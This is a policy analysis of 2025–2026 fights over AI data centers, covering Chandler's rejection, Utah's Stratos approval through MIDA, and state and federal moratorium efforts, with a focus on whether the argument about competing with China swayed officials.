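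In the minutes, no council member cites China, national security or preemption, or gives outside pressure as a reason for voting no, although Harris had complained about that pressure to reporters. The public comment closest to the race argument came from Vean Simon III, a resident who said AI was a global industry and cities had to invest to stay competitive. Another resident, Joseph Russo, used preemption as a reason to refuse, saying a recent federal order on AI might make the data center harder for the city to regulate once it was built.

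These members were not opposed to data centers in general. Davis (2024) reported that in June 2024 the council had approved a 243,000-square-foot expansion of another data center in the same corridor. City of Chandler's *City Council regular meeting minutes November 13 2025* (2025) record that the council postponed the Active Infrastructure vote and, the same night, approved extra water for a data center at 2121 South Price Road, 7 to 0, as part of a single vote on routine business.

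### Whether the argument failed or backfired

The simplest explanation is that the race argument did not persuade the council. Ellis heard Sinema make the case in person and thought it was irrelevant. Orlando's record also supports this explanation. In July he had written to Sinema that he was "excited to hear" from her and that the city was making progress in understanding the project's "business model". In November he told Politico, "I need the business case," and in December he voted no because he still didn't have one. He had been friendly to the project throughout, but he asked about customers and jobs both before and after Sinema's warning.

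The other explanation is that Sinema's appearance created the opposition that defeated the project. A few residents had objected much earlier. One wrote to the planning department on April 18, 2025, that Chandler already had at least ten data centers nearby and could not take more, according to letters published by the City of Chandler (2025). But the developer's three neighborhood meetings drew only 28 people in total, and by mid-October the city had received just seven emails against the project. Of the later emails that Phoenix New Times obtained, 36 were against the project and four were in favor, and several writers complained about being threatened. People at the December meeting told the paper that they first learned of the project from video of Sinema. "She activated a whole group of people who may not have known," Harris said.

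Sinema was one of several causes. Adam Baugh, the developer's zoning lawyer, told the council that after the commission's meeting someone had sent mass mailings well beyond the original notice area, which had told more people about the proposal. National news coverage and the approaching vote would also have brought in more messages.

The crowd probably affected some votes more than others. Public anger was clearly part of Harris's decision. He told the developer, "You're asking us to do something that our voters are saying no to," and described shoppers following him around a grocery store to urge a no vote. Hartke's reason was in the staff report before Sinema spoke, and Orlando's doubts about customers did not depend on the crowd. But days before the vote, Phoenix New Times wrote in *Chandler data center project will use ‘unknown’ amount of water* that the council "seems primed" to approve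 the project. It might have lost without the backlash, but a 7–0 defeat would have been unlikely.

People were angry about the threat and that a paid outsider had delivered it in the name of the Trump administration. Their reaction is weak evidence of whether they want the United States to stay ahead of China. At a Hogan Lovells panel on October 22, Sinema instead blamed resistance to data centers on "a lack of understanding around the national security issues".

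Residents who fully understood those issues could still have asked what this building would add. Zygler said the utility had approved the site for 150 MW, about a seventh of what the computers at New Carlisle use. Construction would take about two years, but full power was at least five years away, so a few months of local argument was not the main source of delay. Zygler also justified the location by saying that some nearby companies want responses from their computers in under two milliseconds, which means the computers must be within about eight miles. That was a reason to build in Chandler, but it concerned local business rather than national power. Zygler's one example of harm from delay was that two possible tenants for the offices had gone elsewhere because approval took so long, one of them to neighboring Mesa.

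### Why the threat was weak

In October 2025 no federal law took zoning decisions about data centers away from cities, and there was little sign of one coming. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, told Politico that people in Washington were not talking about overriding zoning. The industry wanted to preempt state rules on AI models, which are separate from local zoning. Sinema's reasoning would have been sound if preemption of zoning had been likely, because a city that expects to lose its veto should trade it for good terms while it can, and Chandler had been offered good terms.

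On the day of Chandler's vote, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on those state rules. It directed White House officials to draft a law for Congress preempting state AI laws, but to exempt otherwise lawful ones on "AI compute and data center infrastructure", apart from "generally applicable permitting reforms". *Building in Arizona's Data Center Boom* (2026), advice to developers from the law firm Snell & Wilmer, concludes that local zoning rules in Arizona, including Chandler's, remained in force.

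The threat had some basis. Snell & Wilmer note that Congress could still pass a broad permitting law, that a later president could revoke the order, and that a developer could sue a city for burdening interstate commerce. Cepand Alizadeh of the Arizona Technology Council, which supported the project, had made a similar constitutional argument to Politico. But these were only possibilities, and Sinema had presented preemption as imminent.

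A threat from the state would have been more believable, as West Virginia's counties had found. But Arizona's governor, Katie Hobbs, had shown little interest in overriding local zoning. In April 2025 she vetoed a bill that would have exempted small nuclear reactors at data centers from zoning in the less populous counties.

### After the vote

The refusal left the 40 acres under their old zoning, which does not allow a data center as the main use. The corridor's rules still let an employer use up to 10% of its building's footprint for a data center that serves its own needs.

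In March 2026 nearby Mesa approved a data center by another developer, EdgeCore, according to The Real Deal's *Mesa officials greenlight smaller EdgeCore data center* (2026). EdgeCore had cut its plan from three buildings to two, but together they will have almost three times the floor space of the one Chandler refused. Like Chandler's officials, Mesa's worried about losing land that could hold more jobs, so in July 2025 they limited new data centers to industrial land.

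Quartz reported that Mark Kelly, a Democratic senator from Arizona, took the defeats in Chandler and Tucson as evidence that technology companies had to change how they approach communities or face a wider revolt. Tucson had rejected an Amazon-linked project a few months before Chandler did. In March 2026, Snell & Wilmer gave developers advice that was nearly the opposite of Sinema's message to Chandler. It told them not to assume that federal preemption would clear the way, and to talk to the city council before committing to a site.

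## The Stratos project in Utah, 2026

In Box Elder County, in rural northern Utah, a state body already had the power to take over land use and taxes on a site once the county consented. Chandler's council, by contrast, could ignore a warning about preemption because no law backed it. In the spring of 2026, the Utah body backed a plan for what its developer called the largest data center in the world, and the three county commissioners approved it ten days later. By December, Republican voters had rejected two of the three commissioners in a primary, and the commission had banned large data centers, though the ban does not apply to this project.

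### The plan and the state body behind it

Kevin O'Leary, a Canadian investor best known for the TV show *Shark Tank*, founded O'Leary Digital with Paul Palandjian, who runs it. Their project, Stratos, would cover 40,000 acres of private land in Hansel Valley, north of the Great Salt Lake. It would burn gas from a pipeline that already crosses the valley and generate up to 9 GW, about twice what Utah uses, according to KSL's *Beyond data centers* (2026). The 9 GW maximum is nearly nine times what the computers at New Carlisle use.

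Utah Business reported that O'Leary and Spencer Cox, Utah's Republican governor, began discussing the project in January 2026, and that Cox's office referred it to the Military Installation Development Authority (MIDA). The Utah Governor's Office gives a different but possibly compatible account in *Frequently Asked Questions Stratos Project Area*, tracing MIDA's role to a request from the undersecretary of the Air Force that it find sites for independent power and computing.

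Utah's legislature created MIDA in 2007, two years after Hill Air Force Base narrowly escaped closure. According to New Lines Magazine's *The AI Boom Sparks a Rural Rebellion in Utah*, legislators wanted development that would bring money to the state and help protect the base. Inside a project area, MIDA works like a local government and can levy taxes, control land use, grant tax breaks and issue bonds. Jerry Stevenson, a state senator on its board, said in 2024 that it had all the powers of a city. Stuart Adams, the president of the state Senate, was the board's longtime chairman.

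The military element of a MIDA project can be small. Stratos is MIDA's seventh project area. The earlier ones include a defense contractor's offices beside the base, but also a ski lodge and a golf center. New Lines found that Stratos had no confirmed customers of any kind. A MIDA official told the commissioners that the project would support military operations and bring in revenue to replace aging infrastructure at Hill. Part of the benefit to the military was therefore money, which another kind of project could also have supplied.

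Salt Lake Magazine reported that state law still required the county's consent because the site was private land with no zoning. *Power, Water, and Preemption*, by the civic group Utah Citizens' Counsel, describes the county's role as changing from regulator to "negotiating partner". Once the county has consented, it cannot withdraw.

### From April 24 to May 4

According to MIDA's minutes, executive director Paul Morris introduced Stratos to the board as one of the largest economic development opportunities in Utah's history. The board spent less than half an hour on the plan for the project area and adopted it on April 24.

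The county commission was due to vote three days later. About 80 people came, and the commissioners postponed the vote for a week, complaining that state lawmakers and MIDA had asked them to rush. "We're brought this in the last hour, and we're expected to hurry," said Tyler Vincent, the chairman. The developer had applied to change the use of the land's water on March 25, a month before most residents heard of the project.

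On May 4 the commissioners met at the county fairgrounds in front of hundreds of protesters and took no public comment. When the shouting grew too loud, Commissioner Boyd Bingham told the crowd to "grow up", and the three left for a side room, where they voted 3 to 0 over a video link to pass two resolutions. One gave the county's consent to the project area, and the other approved an agreement with MIDA on services, revenue and what the commissioners called guardrails. Salt Lake Business Journal's *Rowdy crowd doesn’t deter Box Elder commissioners from approving data center project* (2026) lists limits on noise, light and building heights, and a seat for a local landowner on the committee that reviews designs.

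### The case that Cox and O'Leary made

In November 2025, before Stratos was public, Cox called the growth of data centers "a global arms race" and said that China and Russia would build them if America did not, in an interview carried by Utah Public Radio (2025). He applied the argument to Stratos on April 30, after the county's delay but before its vote. According to KSL's *Cox backs Box Elder County data center proposal*, he said every state had "an obligation" to allow data centers and could not "let China win this technology race". He said of the commissioners' complaint of haste, "I'm so tired of our country taking years to get stuff done."

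Cox's best point was that the site had a gas pipeline and no close neighbors. "If you can't put this here, then we can't put them anywhere," he said. This answers the usual reply to the race argument, that a developer can take a rejected project to the next county, because officials who turn down a site with no close neighbors will probably turn down others. But the commissioners had only asked for more time. KIVI reported that the project would take ten years, and Cox did not explain why it could not wait a few months for approval.

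Cox's best-known remark came on May 11, a week after the county's vote, so it cannot have affected that decision. He was speaking about Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find and exploit software weaknesses on its own. If China had got it first, he said, "it's over", and he added, "If China beats us to that, they lock us down." The Daily Herald quotes him more fully. The fear is reasonable, but it is only weak support for Stratos. Anthropic built Mythos without Stratos, and since the project had no customers, nobody could say whether it would ever train such a model.

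O'Leary framed the race in terms of size. He said on Fox News in late April that Stratos "shows the Chinese and the rest of the world we're not messing around", and he gave television interviews in a hat with the words "Utah National Security", as KUER's *Why ‘Utah National Security’ is a big data center talking point* (2026) describes. In an interview quoted in WNYC's *The small Utah county fighting a massive data center*, he said the state could offer the land, the pipeline and a designation "that can accelerate permitting". He later claimed that China was paying his opponents.

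Some opponents answered the argument directly. James Stambridge, a mechanic and longtime member of a far-right militia, told New Lines that politicians wanted more data centers to beat China when "we already have more than they do". Ben Abbott, an environmental scientist at Brigham Young University who campaigns to save the Great Salt Lake, said the project looked "more like a subsidy for the natural gas industry". Most other opponents talked about the lake, taxes and the speed of the approval.

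### The commissioners' reasons

Vincent is the only commissioner on record as citing national security. At the vote he cited it along with jobs and economic development, according to KSL's *Box Elder County commissioners OK controversial data center proposal*. He also told the crowd that "everybody has property rights", KPCW (2026) reported. Commissioner Lee Perry relied on property rights alone. "Our vote today is not a vote for or against the data center," he said, according to KPCW (2026). He described it as a vote on what owners may do with their land and whether the county could attach conditions.

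Some neighbors also cared about property rights. Tim Douglas, whose family has farmed a few miles from the site since 1914, knew that the heat and the new wells might harm his range. But he told New Lines that if opponents stopped the project, "we're one step closer to people coming to tell me" how to use his own land. The largest seller, Shane Holmgren, owns 16,000 acres of the site. Douglas estimated that this land is so salty that it supports one cow per 150 acres, compared with one per 20 acres on his own.

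The county also had money at stake. The Governor's Office promised it $16.2 million up front, $30 million a year in the early phases and as much as $108 million a year at full size. The county later gave a much lower guaranteed figure, $5.4 million a year, and said that fire, police and ambulance services for the site would cost about the same amount each year if Stratos went ahead without the agreement (Cabrera, 2026, *Box Elder County residents won’t get to vote on data center referendum*). Commissioners who expected the project to come anyway had good reason to take the deal, whatever they thought about China.

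Perry has since defended the vote in these terms. In December he told KSL that the county had little power to block the plan because at the time it had no rules for data centers and no zoning on much of its land (*After Stratos controversy, Box Elder County leaders ban big data centers*).

He is probably right that the county could not have used zoning to stop a landowner from building there that spring. But the resolutions went beyond respecting the owners' rights by letting O'Leary Digital into MIDA, which offered an energy tax of 0.5% instead of 6%, rebates on property tax and perhaps faster permits. A refusal would have put these benefits at risk, and nobody knows whether O'Leary would have gone ahead without them.

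The county may have had another option. On June 10, five weeks after the vote, the same commissioners imposed a 180-day moratorium on building other data centers and used the time to write zoning rules. If they had done this in April, they might have had rules in place before O'Leary Digital was ready to build. The company or the landowners might well have sued, but the commissioners would have had more power than Perry describes.

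### Concessions after the vote

Cox began to retreat within days. On May 8 his office announced that the developer would seek approval only for a first phase of at most 1.5 GW, on less than 2,000 acres and without reducing the lake's water. O'Leary had talked in April of starting with about 3 GW. Cox had therefore already accepted a smaller start when he gave his warning about China on May 11. At the same event he said people were "right to push back" and that the process "wasn't great". Later that month he signed *Utah Executive Order No. 2026 03* (Utah Governor's Office, 2026), which created a "Data Center Framework" for state agencies to follow.

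Adams had voted for Stratos as a member of MIDA's board. On June 1, facing two challengers in the Republican primary, he asked O'Leary to shrink the project by 75% (Knox, 2026, *Trying to get the Stratos data center on the ballot*). O'Leary said this was like selling someone a house and leaving them "the upstairs toilet". Three days later, O'Leary agreed to give up half the land, which left about 20,000 acres.

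### The referendum and the lawsuits

Brenna Williams, a retired econometrician and a Republican, went to the county clerk the morning after the vote to ask for a referendum. Her main complaint was taxes. A property tax increase a few years earlier to pay for schools had hit the county's many retirees hard, and she did not see why they should "support a bunch of billionaires". She and other residents formed a group called Box Elder Accountability Referendum.

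In late May the county attorney, Stephen Hadfield, rejected all three of their applications. Utah voters can challenge a legislative act, which makes a new, generally applicable law, but not an administrative act, which carries out an existing one. Hadfield held that the commissioners had only carried out the MIDA statute, which made their consent irrevocable, and signed a contract about one site.

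The group replied that the commissioners had been free to say no and had handed control of zoning to another body. It cited a 2018 Utah Supreme Court ruling that treated major land decisions as legislative. Like Perry's defense, its case is therefore partly about how much choice the commissioners really had.

The group appealed to a state court in Brigham City on June 3. At the end of July, O'Leary Digital and the county asked the judge to dismiss the case, according to KSL NewsRadio's *O’Leary Digital, Box Elder County press court to dismiss data center foes’ lawsuit* (2026). The appeal was still pending in mid-September, when Banta (2026) set out both sides' arguments in *A fight over one word could help decide whether Box Elder voters*.

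In a second lawsuit, also filed on June 3, Alliance for a Better Utah, a progressive nonprofit, and five unnamed residents asked a court in Salt Lake City to cancel the approvals. Their first main claim, according to Cabrera (2026) in *Nonprofit’s lawsuit challenges not only Stratos Project, but MIDA’s code*, is that the legislature cannot use irrevocable consent to take away the right to a referendum, which Utah's constitution guarantees. The second is that the constitution bars Adams and Stevenson from sitting on MIDA's board while they serve in the Senate. If the first claim succeeds, it would weaken MIDA's hold on any future project that needs local consent.

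Several opponents have also sued O'Leary and Fox News in federal court for defamation over his claim that they had links to China. None of the three cases had ended by October 1, and on December 3 The Salt Lake Tribune's *Protest period over Stratos Project water rights ends, so what happens next?* (2026) still described litigation as pending.

### The primaries and the new ordinances

Adams, Perry and Bingham all lost Republican primaries in June. KSL reported that Stratos contributed to the two commissioners' defeats, and its article *Data center fallout upends Utah politics, ousting Senate president* (2026) linked Adams's loss to the project as well. Adams's defeat is more surprising because he represented Layton, which is outside Box Elder County and next to Hill Air Force Base. The national security argument should have been more persuasive to Republicans there than anywhere else in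 Utah, yet they voted out the chairman of the agency that legislators had created to protect the base. They may have had other complaints about him, so the result does not prove that they rejected the argument.

In November the county elected two new commissioners (Marchant, 2026, *After data center controversy, the Box Elder County Commission gets two new members*). That month Mike Schultz, the speaker of the Utah House, spoke of a "huge mistake" and said that MIDA should not decide on new data centers (KSL, *A 'huge mistake'*). Schultz had his own reasons to distance himself from Stratos. In the spring, activists had found that he had recently bought thousands of acres near the site, and he later publicly supported the referendum.

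On December 2 the outgoing commission passed two ordinances. The first bans large data centers in the unincorporated parts of the county. It allows smaller ones, which need less than 10 MW of power and less than 10 acre-feet (about 3.3 million gallons) of water a year, if the zoning permits them and county officials have reviewed them. The second zones previously unzoned land, mostly for agriculture. Developers will now have to go to the county's planning commission first. "They won't be able to just circumvent the system," Perry said. Stratos can go ahead under its earlier approval.

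### MIDA's powers and the talk of China

MIDA's legal powers can explain most of what happened in those ten days. MIDA could promise tax breaks on the county's land before the county had voted, and it could replace the county as the land-use authority. The statute made the county's consent permanent, which gave Hadfield a reason to keep the question off the ballot. All of this would have worked the same way for a project unrelated to AI, such as a ski lodge.

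The race argument probably had its greatest effect earlier, on Cox. He already thought of data centers as an arms race before he began talking with O'Leary, and his office sent the project to MIDA at least partly because he saw a military use for it. Under a governor without that view, Stratos might have had to go through ordinary channels. But Cox was also campaigning for more energy production and liked the site for practical reasons, and the January talks were private, so it is hard to say how much the argument influenced him.

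It is even harder to find an effect of the China argument on the county. The commissioners went from delay to approval within a week, during which Cox made his appeal to beat China. But before the vote they also settled the terms on noise, height and revenue with MIDA, and these match the reasons Perry gave. Vincent may have meant what he said about national security, but he also had jobs, tax revenue and property rights to justify the same vote.

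Once the public was angry, Cox and Adams both asked for a smaller project despite the argument about racing China. They did so within a month of the vote, and neither claimed that China had become less of a threat.

### Current size and timetable

Stratos has lost land but not much of its planned power. The developer withdrew its first water application in May and filed a new one on October 15. The new application describes eleven clusters of data centers and 7.5 GW of gas power in fifteen blocks of 500 MW, according to KSL's *Stratos Project water application reveals new details on massive data center*. KSL's December report on the ordinances says 7.5 megawatts, which must be a misprint for gigawatts. At 7.5 MW, Stratos would already meet the county's new limit of 1.5 GW. That limit covers only the first phase, and people involved in the project still talk of 9 GW in the long run.

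The project is behind its first published timetable. Particle News, a news digest, gave a target of about 3 GW by late 2026 and up to 9 GW over a decade. The digest is a weak source for the date, although the 3 GW matches what O'Leary said on television. The target was never realistic, because the developer would have had to supply about three times the power that New Carlisle's computers use, on undeveloped land, in roughly eight months. In December 2026 the developer still lacked the permits it needed to begin construction. Palandjian said in October that the project was "in pre-development" and not on hold, but he gave no schedule, according to KSL's *Box Elder County data center plans quietly edging ahead*. It is too early to judge progress against the ten-year plan.

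MIDA gave the first approvals very quickly, but this has not yet led to earlier construction. The haste may even have delayed the project, because it was one of the things that made people angry enough to sue, and it left the studies and permits for later.

The developer expects the project to consume about 987 acre-feet of water a year. It says this is less than the ranch on the site uses now and that more water will reach the lake. Abbott doubts that the company can generate so much power with so little water. He calculated that doing so would require 10 to 100 times the efficiency of the best gas engines running today.

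By the December 1 deadline, the state engineer, Teresa Wilhelmsen, had received more than 900 formal protests. One came from the state's Division of Wildlife Resources, which warned of harm to its water rights and to wildlife. Wilhelmsen can consider how much water is available, the effect on other users, whether the project is feasible and properly financed, and whether it would harm the public welfare. An argument about China has little bearing on these criteria, except perhaps public welfare. She may take up to 18 months to decide, and anyone who objects to her decision can ask a court to review it.

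## State and national pauses on data center construction, 2026

Box Elder County's moratorium applied only within the county, so a developer could still look for land elsewhere in Utah. In 2026 several states considered statewide pauses, and two members of Congress proposed a national one. The usual reply to the race argument is that a developer can build somewhere else. This reply gets weaker as a pause covers a larger area, and it does not work for a national pause. Politicians used the race argument heavily against the national bill, but governors and state legislators rarely mentioned it when they explained their own decisions.

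### The bill for a national moratorium

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* in the U.S. Senate on March 25, 2026. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, announced it with him and introduced a House version in June. The bill would halt construction and upgrades at any site used to develop or run AI models at scale, and at any site above 20 megawatts that has liquid cooling or can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack.

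The moratorium would last until Congress expressly ended it and passed laws requiring federal approval of AI products before release, preventing job losses from AI, and sharing the industry's wealth with the public. The laws would also have to keep new data centers from raising electricity bills or taking subsidies, and let nearby communities refuse them. Because Congress would have to agree on all of this, the pause could last for years.

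Sanders combined local and safety objections. His findings are mostly about AI itself and include the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will "wipe us out".

Senator John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, replied, "I refuse to help hand the lead in AI to China." He agreed with Interior Secretary Doug Burgum that a moratorium amounted to waving a "surrender flag" (Daly, 2026, *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, Associated Press). Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, which has the country's largest data center market, called the idea "idiocy". He said a moratorium "simply means China is going to move quicker", the Latin Times reported.

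Sanders had partly anticipated this objection. The bill would ban exports of chips and computers for AI data centers to any country without comparable laws, so companies could not escape the moratorium by shipping American hardware to new sites in Europe or the Middle East. But China could keep building with chips it makes itself, and the bill gives it little reason to pause. The bill's findings cite Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as willing to slow down or pause, but both said they would do so only if other countries did the same. Fetterman and Warner therefore had a fair point against this bill, although neither estimated how much of its lead the United States would lose.

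The race argument probably did not decide the bill's fate. Daly reported that the bill was unlikely to advance in either chamber and that most lawmakers in both parties had rejected a moratorium. Republicans controlled Congress, and the White House wanted faster construction. In late April the bill had no cosponsors and was still in the Senate Commerce Committee, according to Legisletter's *S. 4214* (2026). It will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027. The race argument may have been most useful to Democrats such as Warner, who could use it to oppose the bill without appearing to defend technology companies.

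Supporters of a national pause argue that local refusals are not enough because developers can move a project to another state or town, which a national moratorium would prevent. The AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers Until Public Protections Are in Place* describes a project that met opposition in Memphis and moved across the state line to Mississippi, where it affected the same air and water.

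### Maine's veto

In April, Maine's legislature became the first to pass a statewide moratorium on data centers. The bill, LD 307, would have stopped permits for sites larger than 20 MW until November 2027 while a new council studied their effects, according to Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat running for the US Senate, vetoed it on April 24.

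Mills told legislators that a moratorium was "appropriate", given what large data centers had done to the environment and electricity rates in other states. But she objected that the bill did not exempt a $550 million data center planned at a former paper mill in Jay, in her home county. The mill had made up about 22% of the town's tax base when it closed in 2023, and Mills expected the project to bring at least 100 permanent jobs. She said she would have signed the bill if legislators had exempted the project.

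The Office of the Maine Governor's *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307* quotes the veto letter at length and does not mention China. Mills's position also makes little sense as a response to the race argument, because a governor worried about losing to China would not endorse a freeze on every large data center except one. On the same day, she signed a law that excludes data centers from the state's business tax incentives.

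Some supporters of the moratorium doubted Mills's explanation for the veto. In Route Fifty's *Maine governor vetoes landmark data center ban* (2026), Seth Berry, who runs the group Our Power, called the concern about Jay "a pretext and a poor excuse". But Mills had asked legislators for the exemption before they passed the bill. The veto was also awkward for her as a candidate in a Democratic primary, since nearly all the Democratic legislators had supported the moratorium. There is no sign that competition with China was a motive.

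The legislature sustained the veto the following week, so the pause did not take effect. Mills then set up an advisory council by executive order to do the study that LD 307 had called for, according to the Office of the Maine Governor's *Governor Mills Signs Executive Order to Establish Maine Data Center Advisory Council*.

### New York's pause on permits

New York's legislature passed a moratorium bill in June, but Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, had said that municipalities should handle the issue. On July 14 she issued Executive Order 62, which was narrower than the bill and was the first statewide pause in the country.

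The order stops the state's environmental department from issuing discretionary permits for data centers that can use 50 MW or more. It exempts several kinds of site, including those used mainly for manufacturing, medical care or education, according to Foley & Lardner (2026). It applies to applications that were still incomplete. The Washington Examiner's *America’s AI buildout needs clear rules, not moratoriums* explains that developers who already have permits can keep building and that local approvals remain in place.

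Hochul described the pause as lasting up to a year, but the law firm Phillips Lytle (2026) pointed out that the order sets no deadline. The pause ends when the state Department of Public Service finishes an environmental study of the industry.

At the signing, Hochul said that progress should not bring higher utility bills, noise or damage to the water supply. According to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026), the state had a backlog of requests from data centers and other large users to connect nearly 12 GW to the grid by May 2026, and more than 8 GW of those requests had arrived in 2025. Hochul was running for reelection, and high utility bills were an issue in the campaign.

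The China argument came mostly from outside New York. President Trump had warned states that regulating AI would cede ground to China, and Fetterman described Hochul's order as a win for China. Two other supporters of data center construction objected for local reasons. Hochul's Republican opponent, Bruce Blakeman, complained that she was not working with local governments, which he thought should be free to make deals with technology companies. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026) quotes his statement. Mark McManus, president of a plumbers' and pipefitters' union, said the pause "kills good-paying union jobs".

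New York's pause alone is unlikely to affect the balance with China much. The New York and New Jersey market had 657 MW of data center capacity in operation at the end of 2025, compared with 11,275 MW in Virginia, according to Inside Climate News' *New York Becomes First State in the Nation to Pause New Hyperscale Data Centers*. The pause would matter more if other states copied it. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told the outlet that they were likely to do so because New York is a "trendsetter state".

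The pause was still in effect in early December. The Department of Public Service must hold a technical conference by December 31 on connecting large loads and publish proposals by February 12, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause Under Executive Order* (2026). Dalban's *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough* (2026) reported on December 2 that the legislature's stricter bill was on its way to Hochul. The bill would also make developers pay for benefits to host communities and use American iron and steel, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*.

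### Texas stops new grid connections

Texas is a harder case for the race argument because its Republican leaders had worked to attract data centers. On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott told the state's utility commission and ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, to audit every data center waiting to connect. None could move forward until the audit was complete, and Abbott set no end date. The law firm Linklaters notes that the directive does not affect data centers already operating.

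The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026) gives grid reliability as the main reason for the audit. ERCOT was considering requests for more than 474 GW, over five times the state's record peak demand, and about 90% of the requests came from data centers. Developers must now report their public subsidies, power and water sources, plans to limit noise and other effects on neighbors, and owners. Abbott said "Texans must come first," and his office did not mention China or any other country, though the question about owners might help officials look for foreign control.

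Developers cannot soon build most of the projects behind the 474 GW of power requests, which by Lehane's figures is more than nine times the capacity that the whole United States added in 2024. Cobler (2026), in the Texas Tribune article *Data center audit lacks specifics even as Gov. Abbott, industry leaders tout it*, reported that industry leaders praised the audit, while policy experts doubted that it would do much to curb growth. Both reactions may be due to the fact that an audit that removes weak projects could help ERCOT plan for the serious ones.

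Abbott may therefore have paused connections without giving up on rapid construction. But he accepted a delay of unknown length in one of the states most important to the buildout, and he did not treat competition with China as a reason to avoid the delay. Webb (2026), in *Texas governor puts data center grid approvals on hold*, called this a "striking reversal" by a governor up for reelection in November.

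ERCOT had already planned to audit several proposals before Abbott's directive changed the timetable and added requirements, according to *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals* (Cobler, 2026). The most immediate delay came when ERCOT suspended the notices it had planned to send on August 7 telling large users how it had classified their projects, the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke reported. Later in August, ERCOT said it aimed to finish the audit by December, according to *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December* (Walton, 2026).

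### Local vetoes in Pennsylvania and South Dakota

Pennsylvania Governor Josh Shapiro, a Democrat who had supported data centers in the state, signed *Executive Order 2026-05* on August 18, 2026. The order sets conditions for sites that use more than 25 MW, but it is not a moratorium. It stays in force until he or a later governor changes it.

Developers can sign a binding agreement with the state on energy costs, community involvement, jobs and the environment. The state will then review their permit applications as they arrive, but will not issue permits until the project has all its local zoning approvals. If a developer refuses to sign, the state will not begin its review until the project has those approvals. Shapiro also removed data centers from the state's fast-track permit program and barred state agencies from using nondisclosure agreements for them.

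The law firm McGuireWoods argues in *Data Center Legislation*, its guide for developers, that the order gives local communities an effective veto and could work like a moratorium where those communities oppose data centers. West Virginia had taken that power away from its counties a year earlier.

Shapiro's stated reasons were that most proposals were speculative, with no identified customer, and that data centers were raising power costs. The order cites $29.4 billion in charges, 46% of the total cost, from the last four auctions in which PJM, the regional grid operator, bought commitments to supply power in the future. The order does not mention China. Shapiro attributed his change of view to conversations with residents (Pennsylvania Governor's Office, 2026).

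Four days after Shapiro's executive order, Fetterman wrote that "China continues to fuel and benefit from our overreaction", according to the Washington Examiner's *Fetterman rejects data center and AI ‘doomsdaying’ after Shapiro executive order*. The two men share a party and an electorate, but Fetterman was not up for reelection until 2028. Shapiro was campaigning against Republican Stacy Garrity, and each attacked the other for having been too friendly to the industry, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Neither candidate seems to have expected voters to forgive that friendliness for the sake of beating China.

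In South Dakota, Republican state senator Taffy Howard proposed a one-year pause on data centers of 50 MW or more. A Senate committee tied 4 to 4 on a motion to kill the bill, then tabled it 5 to 3 on February 18. Opponents argued that local governments should decide whether to impose moratoriums, according to Mitchell Now's *South Dakota Senate committee kills data center moratorium bill targeting 50-megawatt projects*.

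The South Dakota Legislature then passed the *Data Center Bill of Rights for Citizens* (2026), and the governor signed it on March 24. It applies to data centers of 10 MW or more. They must pay all costs fairly attributable to serving them, and local water suppliers must assess their plans. The act also forbids the state from preempting local limits or bans, though a later legislature could repeal that rule. Thompson and Richesin (2026), in *New data center legislation roundup, April 2026*, write that the act also bars tax exemptions, but the final text does not.

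Nobody mentions China in South Dakota News Watch's (2026) account of the state's debates over data centers. Ryan Budmayr, the head of the state's chamber of commerce, wanted incentives so that South Dakota could compete with other states. He said $500 billion had gone into data centers the previous year and the state "didn't see a dime of it". The Senate narrowly rejected the incentives. Some opponents of data centers didn't want to rely on local control. Liz Tiger of Dakota Rural Action, a conservation group, said residents had turned to the state because they no longer trusted their city and county governments, partly after a disputed rezoning in Sioux Falls.

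### China's empty data centers

Most officials who restricted data centers did not answer the race argument. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, answered it by examining what China had gained from building quickly. In a commentary for Project Syndicate, Zhang (2026) describes a national program that sped up in 2022 to move computing from the crowded east to the west, where land and energy are cheaper. Local governments offered generous subsidies, but many uses, such as chatbots and financial services, need computers near their users to respond quickly. Some western data centers now run at an estimated 20% to 30% of capacity, and China reportedly canceled more than 100 projects between the start of 2024 and mid-2025. The idle equipment also loses value as its AI chips quickly go out of date.

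Zhang argues that local opposition can prevent similar waste in the United States by making developers explain who will use a site and what happens if demand is too low. Chandler's council had asked the developer much the same questions. In Utah, MIDA and the county approved Stratos before it had any confirmed customers.

China's experience is good evidence that rapid building does not guarantee useful capacity. It is weaker evidence that China lacks computing power where it is needed, or that American companies, which are investing mostly for profit, would make the same mistakes. State tax breaks can encourage weak projects in the United States too, however. Zhang also concedes that opposition could go too far and leave the United States without enough computing capacity to compete.

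Her argument supports scrutiny better than it supports a blanket pause, which stops strong and weak projects alike. Robert Mayo, a researcher at North Dakota State University, compares two North Dakota projects in the Washington Examiner's *Data center bans don’t protect communities. They paralyze them* (2026). In Williston, a developer built 800 feet from homes and overwhelmed the local grid. In Ellendale, another chose a remote site, held public meetings and bought surplus wind power, which lowered local electricity rates. The Texas audit and Pennsylvania's agreements are closer than a moratorium to the filter Zhang describes.

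Making developers pay their own costs is another filter. South Dakota and Pennsylvania both adopted it, though Zhang does not discuss it. A speculative developer is less likely to continue if it must pay for new power lines, and residents have less reason to object if their bills will not rise. Seven large companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had already accepted the principle in a White House pledge in March. Shapiro notes in his order that the pledge is not binding.

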